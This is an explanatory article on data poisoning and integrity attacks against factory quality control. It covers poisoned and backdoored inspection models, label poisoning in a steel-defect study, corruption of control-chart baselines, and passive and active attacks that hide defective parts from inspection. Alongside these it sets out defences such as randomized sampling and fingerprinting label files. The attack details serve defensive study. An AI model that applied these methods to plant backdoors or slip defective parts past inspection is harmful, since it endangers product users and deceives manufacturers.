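# Data poisoning and data-integrity attacks on companies' machine learning and industrial quality control

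## How products are checked, how models are trained, and where data can be falsified

Manufacturers use measurements, images and test results to decide which products to ship. Increasingly, they also use the output of machine learning models, which are programs that learn rules from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. An *integrity attack* changes such data or software so that it is wrong but people still trust it. In *data poisoning*, a type of integrity attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train a model so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In a factory, an integrity attack can lead a company to approve defective goods while its own records show that they are sound.

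Security specialists classify attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A thief who copies a brake maker's drawings harms confidentiality but does not affect the brakes. Ransomware that locks the plant's computers harms availability and is soon noticed. An integrity attack leaves the line running and the figures looking normal. According to industry figures cited in *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing* (Rahman and Shafae, 2025), manufacturing was the most attacked industry worldwide for three years in a row and received 25.7% of all cyberattacks in 2023. These figures cover attacks of every kind. Advice to factories often addresses theft. For example, the trade-press article *Cybersecurity in Digital Manufacturing*, from Supply & Demand Chain Executive, gives protecting intellectual property as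 a reason to guard design files and production data.

### One part through the factory

Suppose a company makes a million brake calipers a year. A caliper is the clamp that presses a car's brake pads against the disc. It starts as a design file, a digital drawing that sets the thickness of every wall and the position of every bolt hole. Designers, the customer's engineers, outside toolmakers and the server's administrators can change that file. Rahman and Shafae warn that an intruder in cloud storage can secretly alter a design as well as steal it. A designer who compared the file with an older copy would notice the change, but has little reason to compare them once the design is final.

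Software converts the design into machine instructions, usually in G-code, a language whose commands move the cutting tool and set its speed. Production engineers, machine operators and the firm that services the machine have access to these instructions. A machinist may notice that a wall of the part looks too thin, and Rahman and Shafae count trained staff as a layer of defence. The machine's software offers less protection, because many plants run old but working machines on outdated software that would cost too much to patch.

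During production, sensors record temperatures, cycle times and other process data. Software compares the readings with their usual range, so a cut that takes too long can reveal that a machine's instructions were altered, even when the instruction file looks genuine. This check works only if the readings are true, and whoever made, installed or maintains a sensor may be able to make it send false values. An engineer measuring with a separate instrument would see that the readings differ.

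The next step is inspection. A coordinate measuring machine touches the caliper with a probe to check its dimensions, but it checks only those that a quality engineer has programmed. An attacker who has read the inspection plan can put a weakness where the probe doesn't measure. Rahman and Shafae suggest scanning the whole part in three dimensions and using software to compare the scan with the design. This can reveal the weakness if the design file is genuine, but a caliper cut from an altered file will match that file. Engineers also plot measurements on a control chart, whose limits come from an early stretch of production, to see whether the process has shifted. For surface cracks, a camera photographs each caliper and a model sorts the pictures into good and defective.

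The results go into a quality database. Inspectors, quality managers, database administrators and every program that writes to the database can change an entry, and a typed-in number looks exactly like a measured one. Somebody has to measure the part again to expose a false entry. A manager or a program releases a batch if the records meet the specification, often without anyone measuring the parts at that stage. After that, only the customer can notice the problem, on delivery or in use, and the company faces a recall.

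### One model through its pipeline

Many people are also involved in making the model that sorts the pictures. The company begins by collecting pictures from its own line, from sister plants or from a vendor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, notes that organisations use untrusted outside sources when they cannot afford to gather and label data themselves. Anyone who can add or change pictures in the collection can poison it. A person who looked through the pictures might notice, but *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that today's large neural networks need more examples than anyone can check one by one. If 50 pictures in a collection of 50,000 are poisoned, an engineer who reviews 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one of them.

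Inspectors or a contractor then label each picture. In *label poisoning*, an attacker changes the label but not the picture, so that a cracked caliper counts as good. A second inspector who labels the same pictures independently would catch this. That check fails against *clean-label poisoning*, in which the attacker makes small changes to the picture and the label stays correct. An attacker can also change both the picture and the label. Zhao and colleagues place most backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen signal, in this third group.

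In training, software adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its output agrees with the labels. A firm may train a model from scratch, adapt one it has downloaded, or hire a contractor to do the whole job, and each choice gives different people access to the training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how a supplier can make the model worse at chosen classes by manipulating the randomness in the training software, without altering any pictures or labels. In federated learning, where several sites train one shared model and keep their own data, any site can send a corrupted update. Reading the parameters would not reveal the tampering, because a single parameter means nothing by itself.

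Testing is the company's main opportunity to catch a poisoned model before deploying it. The company runs the model on labelled pictures held back from training and counts the errors. But these test pictures often come from the same collection and the same labellers as the training pictures. If the attacker has also labelled cracked calipers as good in the test pictures, the model's wrong answers match the wrong labels, and the test counts them as correct.

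Engineers deploy the model by copying it to a computer beside the production line. Someone with access to that computer can replace the model or alter the incoming camera pictures. Comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with that of the tested version would reveal a replaced model, but not altered pictures.

When the lighting changes or a mould wears, the company retrains the model on pictures of recent products. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) assume this kind of continuous or periodic updating in their general description of an AI system in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Each round of retraining gives attackers another chance to tamper with the data, even if they never had access to the original pictures. If the harm builds up over many rounds, each version performs almost as well as the last, so engineers who compare only consecutive versions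 will find little wrong.

### Attacks in training and attacks in use

NIST's taxonomy divides attacks on predictive models, the kind that classify or forecast, by the stage at which they happen. *Poisoning* happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples; in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model and its parameters. *Evasion* happens after deployment, when the attacker modifies the input but not the model. For example, relabeling a thousand training pictures of cracked calipers is poisoning, while retouching the picture of one cracked caliper as it leaves the camera is evasion. After an evasion attack, the company can secure the camera and keep the model, but a poisoned model gives wrong answers on genuine pictures, so the company has to retrain it on data it has reason to trust.

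Evasion can use methods as crude as cropping, masking and blurring. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered in these ways to mislead it. Entering false data in the quality database is even simpler. It involves no model, so it falls outside NIST's taxonomy, but it has the same effect on the batch.

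Poisoning attacks also differ in how much they damage. An untargeted attack makes the model less accurate on all kinds of input. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because a model that errs everywhere soon becomes useless. A targeted attack changes the model's answer for a small number of chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers have extended targeted attacks to whole subgroups, which for the caliper maker might be every part from one mould. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that there are limits to how well any defence can work against these subgroup attacks, and they call targeted poisoning in general "notoriously challenging to defend against".

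A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a signal called the trigger. In BadNets, the first backdoor attack, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The model learns to assign any image with the patch to that class. Other researchers have used physical objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, to set off backdoors in face recognition, and a dot of paint on a caliper could work the same way. The attack is precise, but the trigger also has to appear on the bad parts, or in their pictures, after the model has gone into use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and later inputs.

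These definitions of availability and integrity attacks overlap. NIST defines an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system fail at its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. An untargeted attack that makes the caliper model miss more cracks, but not so many that anyone switches it off, fits this definition well. Yet NIST lists a similar attack under availability poisoning, one that causes detectors in industrial control systems to miss real attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues object to such overlaps, since model poisoning appears in NIST's taxonomy under three separate identifiers, and they sort attacks by technique instead. For a factory, whether an attack stops the line or lets it keep shipping matters more than how the attack is classified.

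### Early research, 2006 to 2012

Research on poisoning began in network and email security, with systems much simpler than today's. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues drew up an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and defined an integrity attack as one that results in the detector classing intrusions as normal. They warned that gradual attacks on a continuously trained system may be hard to detect. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent the SpamBayes filter messages stuffed with ordinary words. Once the filter had learned these as spam, it also rejected legitimate mail, and control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make it useless. The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training text, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages,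 they contained over six times as many words as all the others together. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They calculated how changes to a training example would affect the classifier's error, and altered the example step by step in the direction that did most harm. In their handwriting experiments, adding one such image to a training set of 100 raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker knew the training data and could choose the example's label, but conceded that the attacker may not control the label where trusted people do the labelling.

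### What the error figures measure

Barreno and colleagues also proposed checking for poisoning by testing the trained detector on a special set that includes known intrusions. If the detector misses too many, poisoning is suspected. A factory can do the same with known defects. An ordinary test may not be enough.

An inspection model can pass a defective part or reject a good one. The *miss rate* is the share of defective parts that it passes, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of good parts that it rejects. A defective part that leaves the factory is an *escape*. *Recall* is the share of defective parts that the model catches, so a miss rate of 2% is a recall of 98%. *Precision* is the share of rejected parts that are defective. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. *Accuracy* is the share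 of all parts on which the model is right.

Suppose 5,000 of the company's 1,000,000 calipers are defective. An unpoisoned model misses 2% of the defective calipers, and a poisoned one misses 30%. Both wrongly reject 1% of the good calipers.

| | Healthy model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 4,900 | 3,500 |
| Escapes | 100 | 1,500 |
| Good parts rejected | 9,950 | 9,950 |
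| Accuracy | 98.995% | 98.855% |
| Recall | 98% | 70% |
| Precision | 33.0% | 26.0% |
| F1 score | 49.4% | 37.9% |

Escapes rise fifteenfold, but accuracy falls by only 0.14 percentage points. Good parts outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, and accuracy weighs every part equally, so it mostly measures how often the model passes good parts. A system that passed every caliper would catch no bad ones and still be 99.5% accurate, which is higher than either model in the table.

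Recall and F1 reveal the change only if the company knows which parts are truly defective. In daily production it sees only the rejected parts, whose number drops from 14,850 to 13,450, and a plant manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in quality. A small random sample may not reveal the change either, because 1,000 calipers contain about five defective ones, and a model with a 30% miss rate has a 17% chance of catching all five. With 500 *seeded reference parts*, which independent measurement has shown to be defective, the healthy model would miss about 10 and the poisoned one about 150.

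Narrower attacks change the overall figures less. Suppose that 200 of the 5,000 defects are hairline cracks beside a bolt hole, and that a targeted attack makes the model pass all of them while its other answers stay the same. If it missed 2% of these cracks before, escapes rise by 196, the overall miss rate goes from 2% to 5.9%, and accuracy drops by about 0.02 points. The attack is obvious only if somebody calculates the miss rate for that type of crack. A backdoor can leave every figure unchanged, because no test part carries the trigger. This is consistent with Vassilev and colleagues, who judge that precision, recall, accuracy and F1 usually expose availability poisoning because it degrades them heavily, but who do not claim the same for targeted attacks or backdoors.

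### Who could do it, and with what access

NIST describes attackers by their capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. NIST also lists a restriction, "label limit", which means the attacker cannot choose the labels. Attackers also differ in knowledge, from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system, to "black-box" attackers, who know little or nothing about it.

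Insiders already have most of what an attacker needs. A labeller controls labels, a data engineer controls the training set, and a quality manager can edit the database, all without breaking in. Their motive may be as ordinary as meeting a production target or hiding a bad batch. Suppliers have similar access because the company brings their data, sensors, software and pretrained models into its own systems. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

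To falsify a company's data, a rival usually has to bribe an insider or break in, unless the system learns from data that outsiders send. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who sends a customer spam containing the names of competing firms, their products and their staff, so that the customer's filter learns to discard the competing bids. Outsiders have no comparable way to add images to a brake factory's collection. A state can spend years on an intrusion and write software for one plant's equipment, but it still needs detailed knowledge of the process and the inspection plan to keep the damage from being noticed.

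Activists and extremists mostly have access to public channels. Cinà and colleagues mention a group that uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as Jewish baby strollers, to poison Google's image search. The same method would affect a manufacturer's model only if the model were trained on public images or on photographs that customers send in.

It is uncertain how likely these attacks are. Cinà and colleagues cite a survey in which companies that deploy machine learning named poisoning as their greatest concern. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over training, and they list few real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Spammers sent millions of messages to mis-train Gmail's filter. Someone submitted variants of a ransomware family to the virus-sharing service VirusTotal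 until its classifier got that family wrong. All of these systems took in data from strangers and kept learning from it. A factory's inspection model seldom takes in data from strangers, so employees and suppliers have the easiest access to its training data.

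## Control charts and measuring machines: the Virginia Tech studies

Factories were calculating rules from their own data long before they used machine learning. The control chart is about the simplest model there is. Engineers set its limits using measurements from an early stretch of production, called the baseline period, and judge all later production by those limits. Anyone who distorts the baseline measurements changes what counts as normal. Anomaly detectors trained on plant data have the same weakness, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough to work out the damage to a control chart.

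### How a control chart gets its limits

Suppose the caliper maker monitors the width of the bore, the round hole in which the brake piston slides, which should be 54.00 mm. During the baseline period, engineers measure several hundred calipers and discard readings that show the process was unstable. They calculate the average of the remaining readings and their standard deviation, a measure of how far readings typically lie from the average. They draw limits three standard deviations above and below the average. If the average is 54.00 mm and the standard deviation is 0.01 mm, the limits are 53.97 and 54.03 mm. A later reading outside these limits is a signal to look for a cause. The limits are separate from the specification, the range of widths the customer will accept, which here is 53.95 to 54.05 mm.

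A healthy process also gives a reading outside the limits now and then. If its readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 0.27% of them, or about one in 370, fall outside.

Suppose an attacker shifts the average bore by two standard deviations, to 54.02 mm. The upper limit is then only one standard deviation above the new average, so each reading has a 0.159 probability of giving a signal. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.159, or about 6 readings. If the attacker had also corrupted the baseline, so that the standard deviation seemed to be 0.015 mm, the limits would be 4.5 true standard deviations from the centre, and the upper limit would be 2.5 above the shifted average. The probability of a signal would fall to 0.006 per reading, and the average wait would grow to about 161 readings.

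If the company measures one caliper in every hundred, about 6 readings cover about 630 calipers, of which on average fewer than one is out of specification. In 161 readings the line makes about 16,100 calipers, of which about 22 are too wide. At a million calipers a year, the shift goes unnoticed for about six days instead of less than six hours.

An engineer may notice the widened limits because the chart hardly ever gives a false alarm. In a year of 10,000 readings, a correct chart should give about 27 false alarms, while a chart with limits at 4.5 standard deviations should give an average of 0.07. An engineer who sees a year without alarms should therefore recalculate the limits from fresh measurements, although a manager may take such a year as proof of a stable process.

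An attacker can corrupt the baseline without touching the chart or its data. For a chart of single readings, engineers often estimate the standard deviation from the moving range, which is the gap between each reading and the one before it:

limits = average reading ± 3 × (average moving range ÷ 1.128)

The number 1.128 converts the average gap between consecutive readings into a standard deviation, but only if the readings are independent. If large and small parts tend to alternate, the gaps grow and the control limits widen. In a Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Quality Control Tools for Cyber-Physical Security of Production Systems*, Elhabashy (2018) simulated an attacker who machines the baseline parts to alternate in this way. The attacker later changes the average size of the parts and makes them vary more. Of 250 later readings, 95 (38%) fell outside the limits that an untampered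 baseline would have given, but none fell outside the widened limits.

In the equation that generated the altered baseline parts, sizes vary more than twice as much as those of genuine parts, so the attacker has to make worse parts just when engineers are studying the process. An engineer who plotted each reading against the previous one would see the alternation. The attacker could avoid making bad parts by editing the baseline figures in the database instead, but a company that kept some of its baseline parts could measure them again and find that the figures don't match.

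### Attacks on machines, on measurements and on both

Elhabashy classifies attacks by whether they affect manufacturing, quality control or both. The classification, also published as a journal article, *A cyber-physical attack taxonomy for production systems*, is written from the attacker's point of view. It covers the attacker's aim, the part of the factory the attack has to affect, the method and the location. The aim may be to stop production, let more defective parts through or change what the product does in use.

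An attack on quality control alone doesn't change the parts. It can make good parts look bad, which stops the line, or make bad parts look good, which works only if the factory already makes some bad parts. An attack on manufacturing alone changes the parts, but succeeds only if inspection happens to miss the changes. A joint attack involves both manufacturing and quality control. In a *passive* joint attack, the attacker learns how the factory inspects its parts and changes them where inspection will not detect it. In an *active* one, the attacker changes the parts and falsifies the inspection.

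| Attack | Example for the caliper | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control only | A wider tolerance in the database lets naturally oversized bores pass | Checking the tolerance against the customer's drawing |
| Manufacturing only | The machine cuts the bore too wide | Ordinary inspection |
| Joint, passive | The machine thins a wall that the probe never touches | Scanning or weighing the whole part |
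| Joint, active | The machine cuts the bore too wide and the measuring machine reports a normal one | Measuring with a separate instrument |

Most of the Virginia Tech work concerns passive attacks. Elhabashy gives two reasons: they may be easier to carry out and therefore more common, and better inspection methods can help counter them. Even a very good control chart will show false data if the attacker can rewrite the measurements.

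All of these attacks start in software, and most of them alter a physical part. More recently, Rahman and Shafae have also included attacks that start in the physical world and corrupt the data. For example, someone who warms a temperature sensor by hand puts a false reading into the records without breaking into any computer.

### Mistakes that help the attacker

A passive attack needs a gap in the inspection, and Elhabashy distinguishes two ways such gaps arise. In the first, which the dissertation calls "exploiting bad decisions", the factory has collected data that would reveal the attack but analyses it wrongly. In the second, "making decisions bad", the analysis is sound but the factory never collected the necessary data because its engineers did not plan for an adversary.

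Companies often analyze their control charts incorrectly even without an attacker. Elhabashy's collected cases include a 1994 study by Bird and Dale of a supplier of precision metal parts for cars, whose control charts had limits only during the day shift. Wood and Preece reported in 1992 that two of the three companies they visited had calculated their limits incorrectly. One had used the wrong equations, and the other wanted its charts to look more like textbook examples. These studies are old, and software now does much of this arithmetic. But specialists who develop quality-control software told the Virginia Tech researchers that one basic mistake remains more common than one would expect: plotting the averages of samples without also plotting their spread.

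To show the effect of that mistake, Elhabashy simulated samples of five parts each. The attacker made two parts in a sample larger and two smaller by about the same amount, so the average hardly moved. The chart of averages looked the same with and without the attack. A second chart, showing the difference between the largest and smallest part in each sample, flagged every altered sample.

Another simulation concerned factories that draw the customer's specification limits on the chart in place of the control limits. The part had a specification of 2 to 8 units, an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The chart showed averages of five parts, which vary less than single parts do, so the correct limits were about 3.7 and 6.3. When the attacker raised the average by 1.5 units for 100 samples, the correct limits flagged 62% of them and the specification limits flagged none. At the new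 average of 6.5, about 7% of parts would be larger than 8 units, and the factory would ship these defective parts without any warning from its chart.

In these cases the factory can defend itself by following textbook practice. Gaps in the data are harder to close because they result from reasonable decisions about what to measure. A quality engineer may check the diameter of a turned cylinder at both ends and in the middle, which is enough to detect a worn tool, but an attacker who knows the three places can make the cylinder bulge between them. A measuring machine programmed to check the size and position of a bracket's ten mounting holes will not detect an eleventh. A factory that inspects every third part will find any lasting fault, but an attacker who works out the pattern can alter only the parts in between.

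People do not reliably notice defects that measuring instruments miss. Elhabashy describes an exercise that Wells and colleagues published in 2014, in which engineering students had a milling machine cut a test piece from secretly altered instructions. None of the seven groups worked out that there had been an attack, although the dimensions were considerably wrong. Three groups did not measure the piece, because it "looked correct". Experienced machinists might do better, but in a highly automated plant they may never handle the part.

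### The jet-engine bracket

The Virginia Tech group also tried a passive attack in a working manufacturing centre. *An approach to cyber-physical vulnerability assessment for intelligent manufacturing systems* (DeSmit, Elhabashy and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for finding weak points in a factory. The researchers tested it on a jet engine bracket at the Commonwealth Center for Advanced Manufacturing, a partner of the university. They knew that a coordinate measuring machine would inspect the bracket, and they obtained the dimensions and tolerances used in that inspection. They then altered three features that the inspection did not cover. The bracket was cut with these changes and passed the inspection, and the changes were hard to see by eye.

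Elhabashy, who helped carry out the attack, writes in one chapter of the dissertation that the team altered the design file, and in another that it altered the tool-path files, which guide the cutter. The difference matters for detection, because a scan of the finished bracket would expose an altered tool path but would match an altered design file.

The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but it provides little evidence of how difficult it would be for an outsider, because the researchers had the facility's cooperation and did not have to break in or guess the inspection plan. They altered only one product, so the experiment does not provide a miss rate, and Elhabashy does not say how much the changes would have weakened the bracket.

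A real attack of this kind might last for months, judging by figures Elhabashy cites from the security company Mandiant. Half of the intrusions Mandiant counted in 2013 and 2014 went unnoticed for more than 200 days, and in 2014 outsiders discovered 69% of them. For the caliper maker, 200 days would mean almost 550,000 calipers. The comparison is loose, because Mandiant's cases were mostly data thefts, which leave no faulty product to find. A customer may notice that a bracket doesn't fit, or an assembly worker may see a hole that shouldn't be there. But the attacker in the bracket experiment chose features with inspection in mind, and a fault that appears only under load could take longer to discover than a data theft.

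### Why active attacks are hard to coordinate

An active attacker can hide any change in the part by falsifying measurements, so they don't have to look for a gap. Suppose the attacker makes the drilling machine use an oversized bit. The measuring machine calculates the size of a hole partly from the diameter of the ball at the tip of its probe, so if the attacker enters a false diameter, the holes appear to be the right size.

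Timing is the first difficulty, because parts take time to travel from the drill to the measuring machine. If 40 calipers are waiting between the two and the attacker changes both machines at once, the measuring machine applies the false correction to 40 good calipers and measures their holes as too small. Inspectors would stop the line before the first bad caliper arrived. If the attacker changes the measuring machine too late, it measures the first bad calipers correctly. The attacker has to know how many parts are waiting, and that number changes whenever a machine stops or an operator takes a break.

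Factories also keep the same information in more than one place. In Elhabashy's example, the measuring machine shows a report to its operator and sends the readings to a quality database. An attacker who falsifies only the operator's report leaves the true readings in the database, where a quality engineer can find them. Falsifying both takes two coordinated changes, and each further record adds another. The attacker could instead widen the tolerance at its source, so that every later station receives the same false value. But this has to happen while the factory is setting up production, before the stations receive their copies.

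These difficulties protect a factory only if its records are separate. If the operator's report and the engineer's report both draw on one database, a single change to it falsifies both. The difficulties also don't stop a manager who edits the database after the measurements are in, since the manager doesn't have to alter a machine or calculate a delay.

Many modern plants also keep their instructions in one place. In *Attacks on Smart Manufacturing Systems* (2020), Maggi and Pogliani examined a small teaching factory at Politecnico di Milano, as part of a joint project between the university and the security company Trend Micro. The factory cost about €250,000 and makes toy mobile phones. It has seven stations, including a drill, a press and a camera, as well as an industrial robot. A manufacturing execution system, the software that turns orders into work plans for the machines, connects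 the stations to the business software. The execution system's messages to the machines' controllers were unencrypted.

Maggi and Pogliani built working demonstrations of five attacks, one of which altered data in this system. They concluded that a slight change in one of its databases could lead to damaged goods unless the software had specific protection against it. The machine would work correctly but follow a false work plan. If inspection takes its target values from the same database, the damaged part will also match the record, so the attacker needs only one change to damage the part and hide the damage from inspection. The risk depends largely on how a plant has arranged its software, and Maggi and Pogliani warn against generalizing from their one laboratory to all smart factories.

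### Random sampling as a defence

Many passive attacks work because inspection is predictable. Elhabashy's main remedy is to randomize inspection, which the dissertation tests in simulations with a million runs per case. In each group of ten parts, the factory inspects one, normally the tenth, and the attacker alters one of the other nine.

The table shows the average number of parts the factory makes before the control chart gives a signal. The shift is the change in the altered parts, measured in standard deviations.

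| Shift | Always the tenth part | About every tenth part, up to two early or late | One random part in each ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,702 | 3,713 | 3,702 |
| 1 | 3,710 | 2,144 | 2,121 |
| 2.5 | 3,703 | 364 | 296 |
| 5 | 3,703 | 169 | 95 |
| 10 | 3,699 | 166 | 93 |

With fixed sampling, the chart signals about once in 3,700 parts whether or not there is an attack, regardless of the size of the shift, and every signal is a false alarm. With random sampling, a shift of 2.5 standard deviations produces a signal after 296 parts on average. The middle column represents an inspector who doesn't count carefully. Each counting error carries over to the next inspection, so the inspected position gradually wanders, which provides much of the benefit of deliberate randomness.

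Random sampling limits how quickly any chart can detect an attack. Only one inspected part in ten is altered, so about nine altered parts go by before the first signal, even if the change is enormous. At a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, the number is 29. At a shift of one standard deviation, more than half of the signals are still false alarms. Even a true signal may not expose the attack, because an engineer who sees one odd reading will probably measure the next few parts, find them normal and put the reading down to chance. To find the attack, the engineer would have to keep the odd part and ask why it was different.

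When the factory monitors a single measurement, picking parts at random barely reduces its ability to detect ordinary faults. A worn tool affects every part, so it doesn't matter which one the inspector picks. The number of inspections and the rate of false alarms stay the same. Elhabashy also tested a plan in which each part has a one-in-ten chance of inspection, independently of the others. It detected attacks about equally well, but some groups of ten got several inspections and others none, so Elhabashy recommends picking exactly one part from each group.

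Random sampling does not repair a corrupted baseline. If an attacker applies the earlier shift of two standard deviations to one caliper in ten, and the plant measures one caliper chosen at random from each ten, a chart with correct limits signals after about 55 readings, or 550 calipers. With limits at 4.5 standard deviations, it takes almost 1,600 readings, or 16,000 calipers. The choice also has to stay secret until the machine has finished the part. If software draws up the week's random schedule on Monday and stores it on the plant's network, an attacker who can read it can still avoid the calipers that will be measured.

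### Many measurements on one part

When a product has dozens of dimensions, the manufacturer must also choose which to measure. If the selection is fixed, an attacker can alter the other dimensions without the inspection catching it, but measuring everything is expensive. Elhabashy tested a plan that measures every part but chooses a new random set of dimensions each time. The results go into a Hotelling T² chart, which combines several measurements into one number showing how far the part as a whole is from normal. The alternative plan measured every dimension and charted those with the largest readings.

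Here randomness does reduce sensitivity. Elhabashy accepts that measuring everything detects changes faster, and therefore compares the plans by cost, at $5 per measurement and $10 per hour of defective production. For a product with 100 dimensions and a very small shift, measuring everything cost about six times as much as measuring a random ten. With a larger shift and a random 60, the order reversed, and the random plan cost about two and a half times as much because it took so much longer to signal. (The dissertation labels the savings as percentages, but they make sense only as multiples. Where both plans measure every dimension, the printed savings vary by about 0.02, which is normal scatter for 10,000 simulation runs if it means 2%, and far too little if it means 0.02%.)

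These results depend heavily on the model's assumption that two measurements cost as much as an hour of bad production. For a maker of brake parts, a few defective parts that reach customers can lead to a recall. It would assign a much higher cost to an hour of bad production, which would strengthen the case for measuring everything.

More dimensions also require a longer baseline period. Elhabashy cites recommendations by Chen and Pan of 450 baseline parts for a chart that combines three dimensions and 1,200 for one that combines ten. The simulations used only 500, even for 100 dimensions, on the grounds that real factories seldom have more. The limits of a chart with so many dimensions are therefore uncertain at first, and collecting more parts to improve them gives an attacker more time to interfere.

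Inspecting dimensions chosen at random from a list will never find an eleventh hole, because the hole is not on the list. For such changes, Elhabashy suggests measuring things customers do not care about but an attacker would find hard to keep constant, such as the weight of a part or the time it takes to make. *Defending against product-oriented cyber-physical attacks on machining systems*, a later article, also looks for attacks on machined parts through their physical effects. An extra hole 8 mm wide through 10 mm of steel removes about 4 grams. A scale would show the difference, as long as normal parts vary by less than that and the target weight does not come from the altered design file.

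## Poisoned training images in factory inspection: the steel study and two others

Steel mills use cameras to look for surface defects such as cracks, because these hardly change a sheet's weight or dimensions and so scales and measuring probes miss them. Mills increasingly use machine learning to interpret the pictures. An attacker can poison such a model by altering its training pictures or their labels, and in steel inspection false labels have turned out to do far more damage than altered pictures.

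### What a drawn box teaches

One sheet can have several defects, so a mill may use an *object detector*, a model that marks each defect in a picture with a rectangle and names its type. To make training examples, people draw a box around every defect and choose a class for it, such as "scratch" or "critical crack". Many detectors work in a single stage. As *Steel surface defect detection based on multi-scale dynamic convolution* explains, they predict class probabilities and box coordinates for all the objects in a picture at once. Training software compares the predictions with the drawn boxes and calculates a penalty, which in simplified form is:

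penalty = class error + box error + detection error

The class error is high if the detector gives a low probability to the class the person chose. The box error grows with the mismatch between the predicted box and the drawn one. The detection error covers predicted boxes where the person drew none, and drawn boxes that the detector missed. The software adjusts the model's parameters over thousands of pictures to minimize the total of the three errors.

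The effect of a poisoned example on the detector depends on which part the attacker changes. If they change the class from "critical crack" to "scratch", the detector learns to underrate such cracks. If they shrink the box, it learns to report cracks as smaller than they are. If they delete the box, it learns that the crack is sound steel, because the software treats every area without a box as background. If they change only the pixels, the box and class are still correct, and the detector learns that a critical crack can also look like the one in the altered image.

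A detector poisoned to report false sizes can pass a test even when the test's own boxes are correct. Engineers usually score a predicted box by its *intersection over union*, the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A common rule counts the defect as found if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose a patch of scale is 40 mm long and 20 mm wide, and the poisoned detector draws a box of 30 by 15 mm inside it. The score is 450 ÷ 800, or 0.56, so the defect counts as found. But if the mill rejects patches longer than 35 mm, this one is accepted because its predicted length is only 30 mm. An engineer has to compare the predicted and true lengths to catch the attack.

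Deliberately false labels are also hard to tell from honest mistakes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows three kinds of label error from four public datasets: missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. An attacker would make the same three changes to get a detector to miss defects, misjudge their size or misjudge their severity.

### What the steel study found

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland compared the two kinds of poisoning in *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), which they presented at a conference in Granada that May. They trained a popular object detection model on pictures from industrial steel manufacturing, poisoning the pictures in some experiments and the labels in others. They tried to make the detector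 misjudge how critical or how large a defect was, or miss it.

Label poisoning could cause significant errors in both size and criticality with less than 12% of the training data altered. Image poisoning had little effect on inspection accuracy, even when the researchers altered more than half of the images in a class. Their abstract does not list missed defects among the effects of label poisoning at the 12% level.

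One of these percentages is a share of a single class, and the other is a share of all the training data. In a dataset with six classes of equal size, half of one class is 8.3% of the whole, so "more than half of a class" and "less than 12% of the training data" could describe similar numbers of pictures. If so, an attacker who altered about the same number of pictures would do serious damage by changing the labels but little by changing the pixels.

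An example shows how 12% can be enough. Suppose a mill has 6,000 training pictures, 1,000 for each of six classes, and an attacker relabels 600 critical cracks as scratches. That is 10% of the data but 60% of the critical cracks. If the relabelled cracks look like the others, training pushes the model towards giving any critical crack a 60% chance of being a scratch and a 40% chance of being a critical crack. The model picks the more likely class, so it classifies nearly every critical crack as a scratch. If the attacker had spread the 600 false labels evenly over the six classes, 90% of the labels in each class would still be right, and so would most of the model's answers.

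The same arithmetic could explain why missed defects may be harder to cause. If the attacker deletes the boxes from 60% of the critical cracks, the detector's confidence in such cracks falls to about 40%. A mill that acts only on detections above 50% would miss them, but one that acts on everything above 25% would still find them, though with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would not correct a wrong class or size. This explanation is a guess, since real detectors do not follow the proportions exactly.

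Altering pixels is a weaker attack because the labels stay correct. A picture of a critical crack with added noise still shows the crack and is still labelled "critical crack". Engineers often blur, darken or add noise to training pictures themselves to help a model handle poor images. Pictures from the production line also lack the attacker's alteration, so whatever the detector has learned about it rarely affects its results.

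### What this means for labelling work

Protecting the pictures but not the labels therefore leaves a mill open to the more dangerous kind of tampering. A drawn box is usually stored in a text file as four numbers and a class name. Someone who can edit that file can shrink thousands of boxes without changing the pictures, so the pictures' digital fingerprints will still match. The mill also needs fingerprints of the label files and a record of who changed which label and when.

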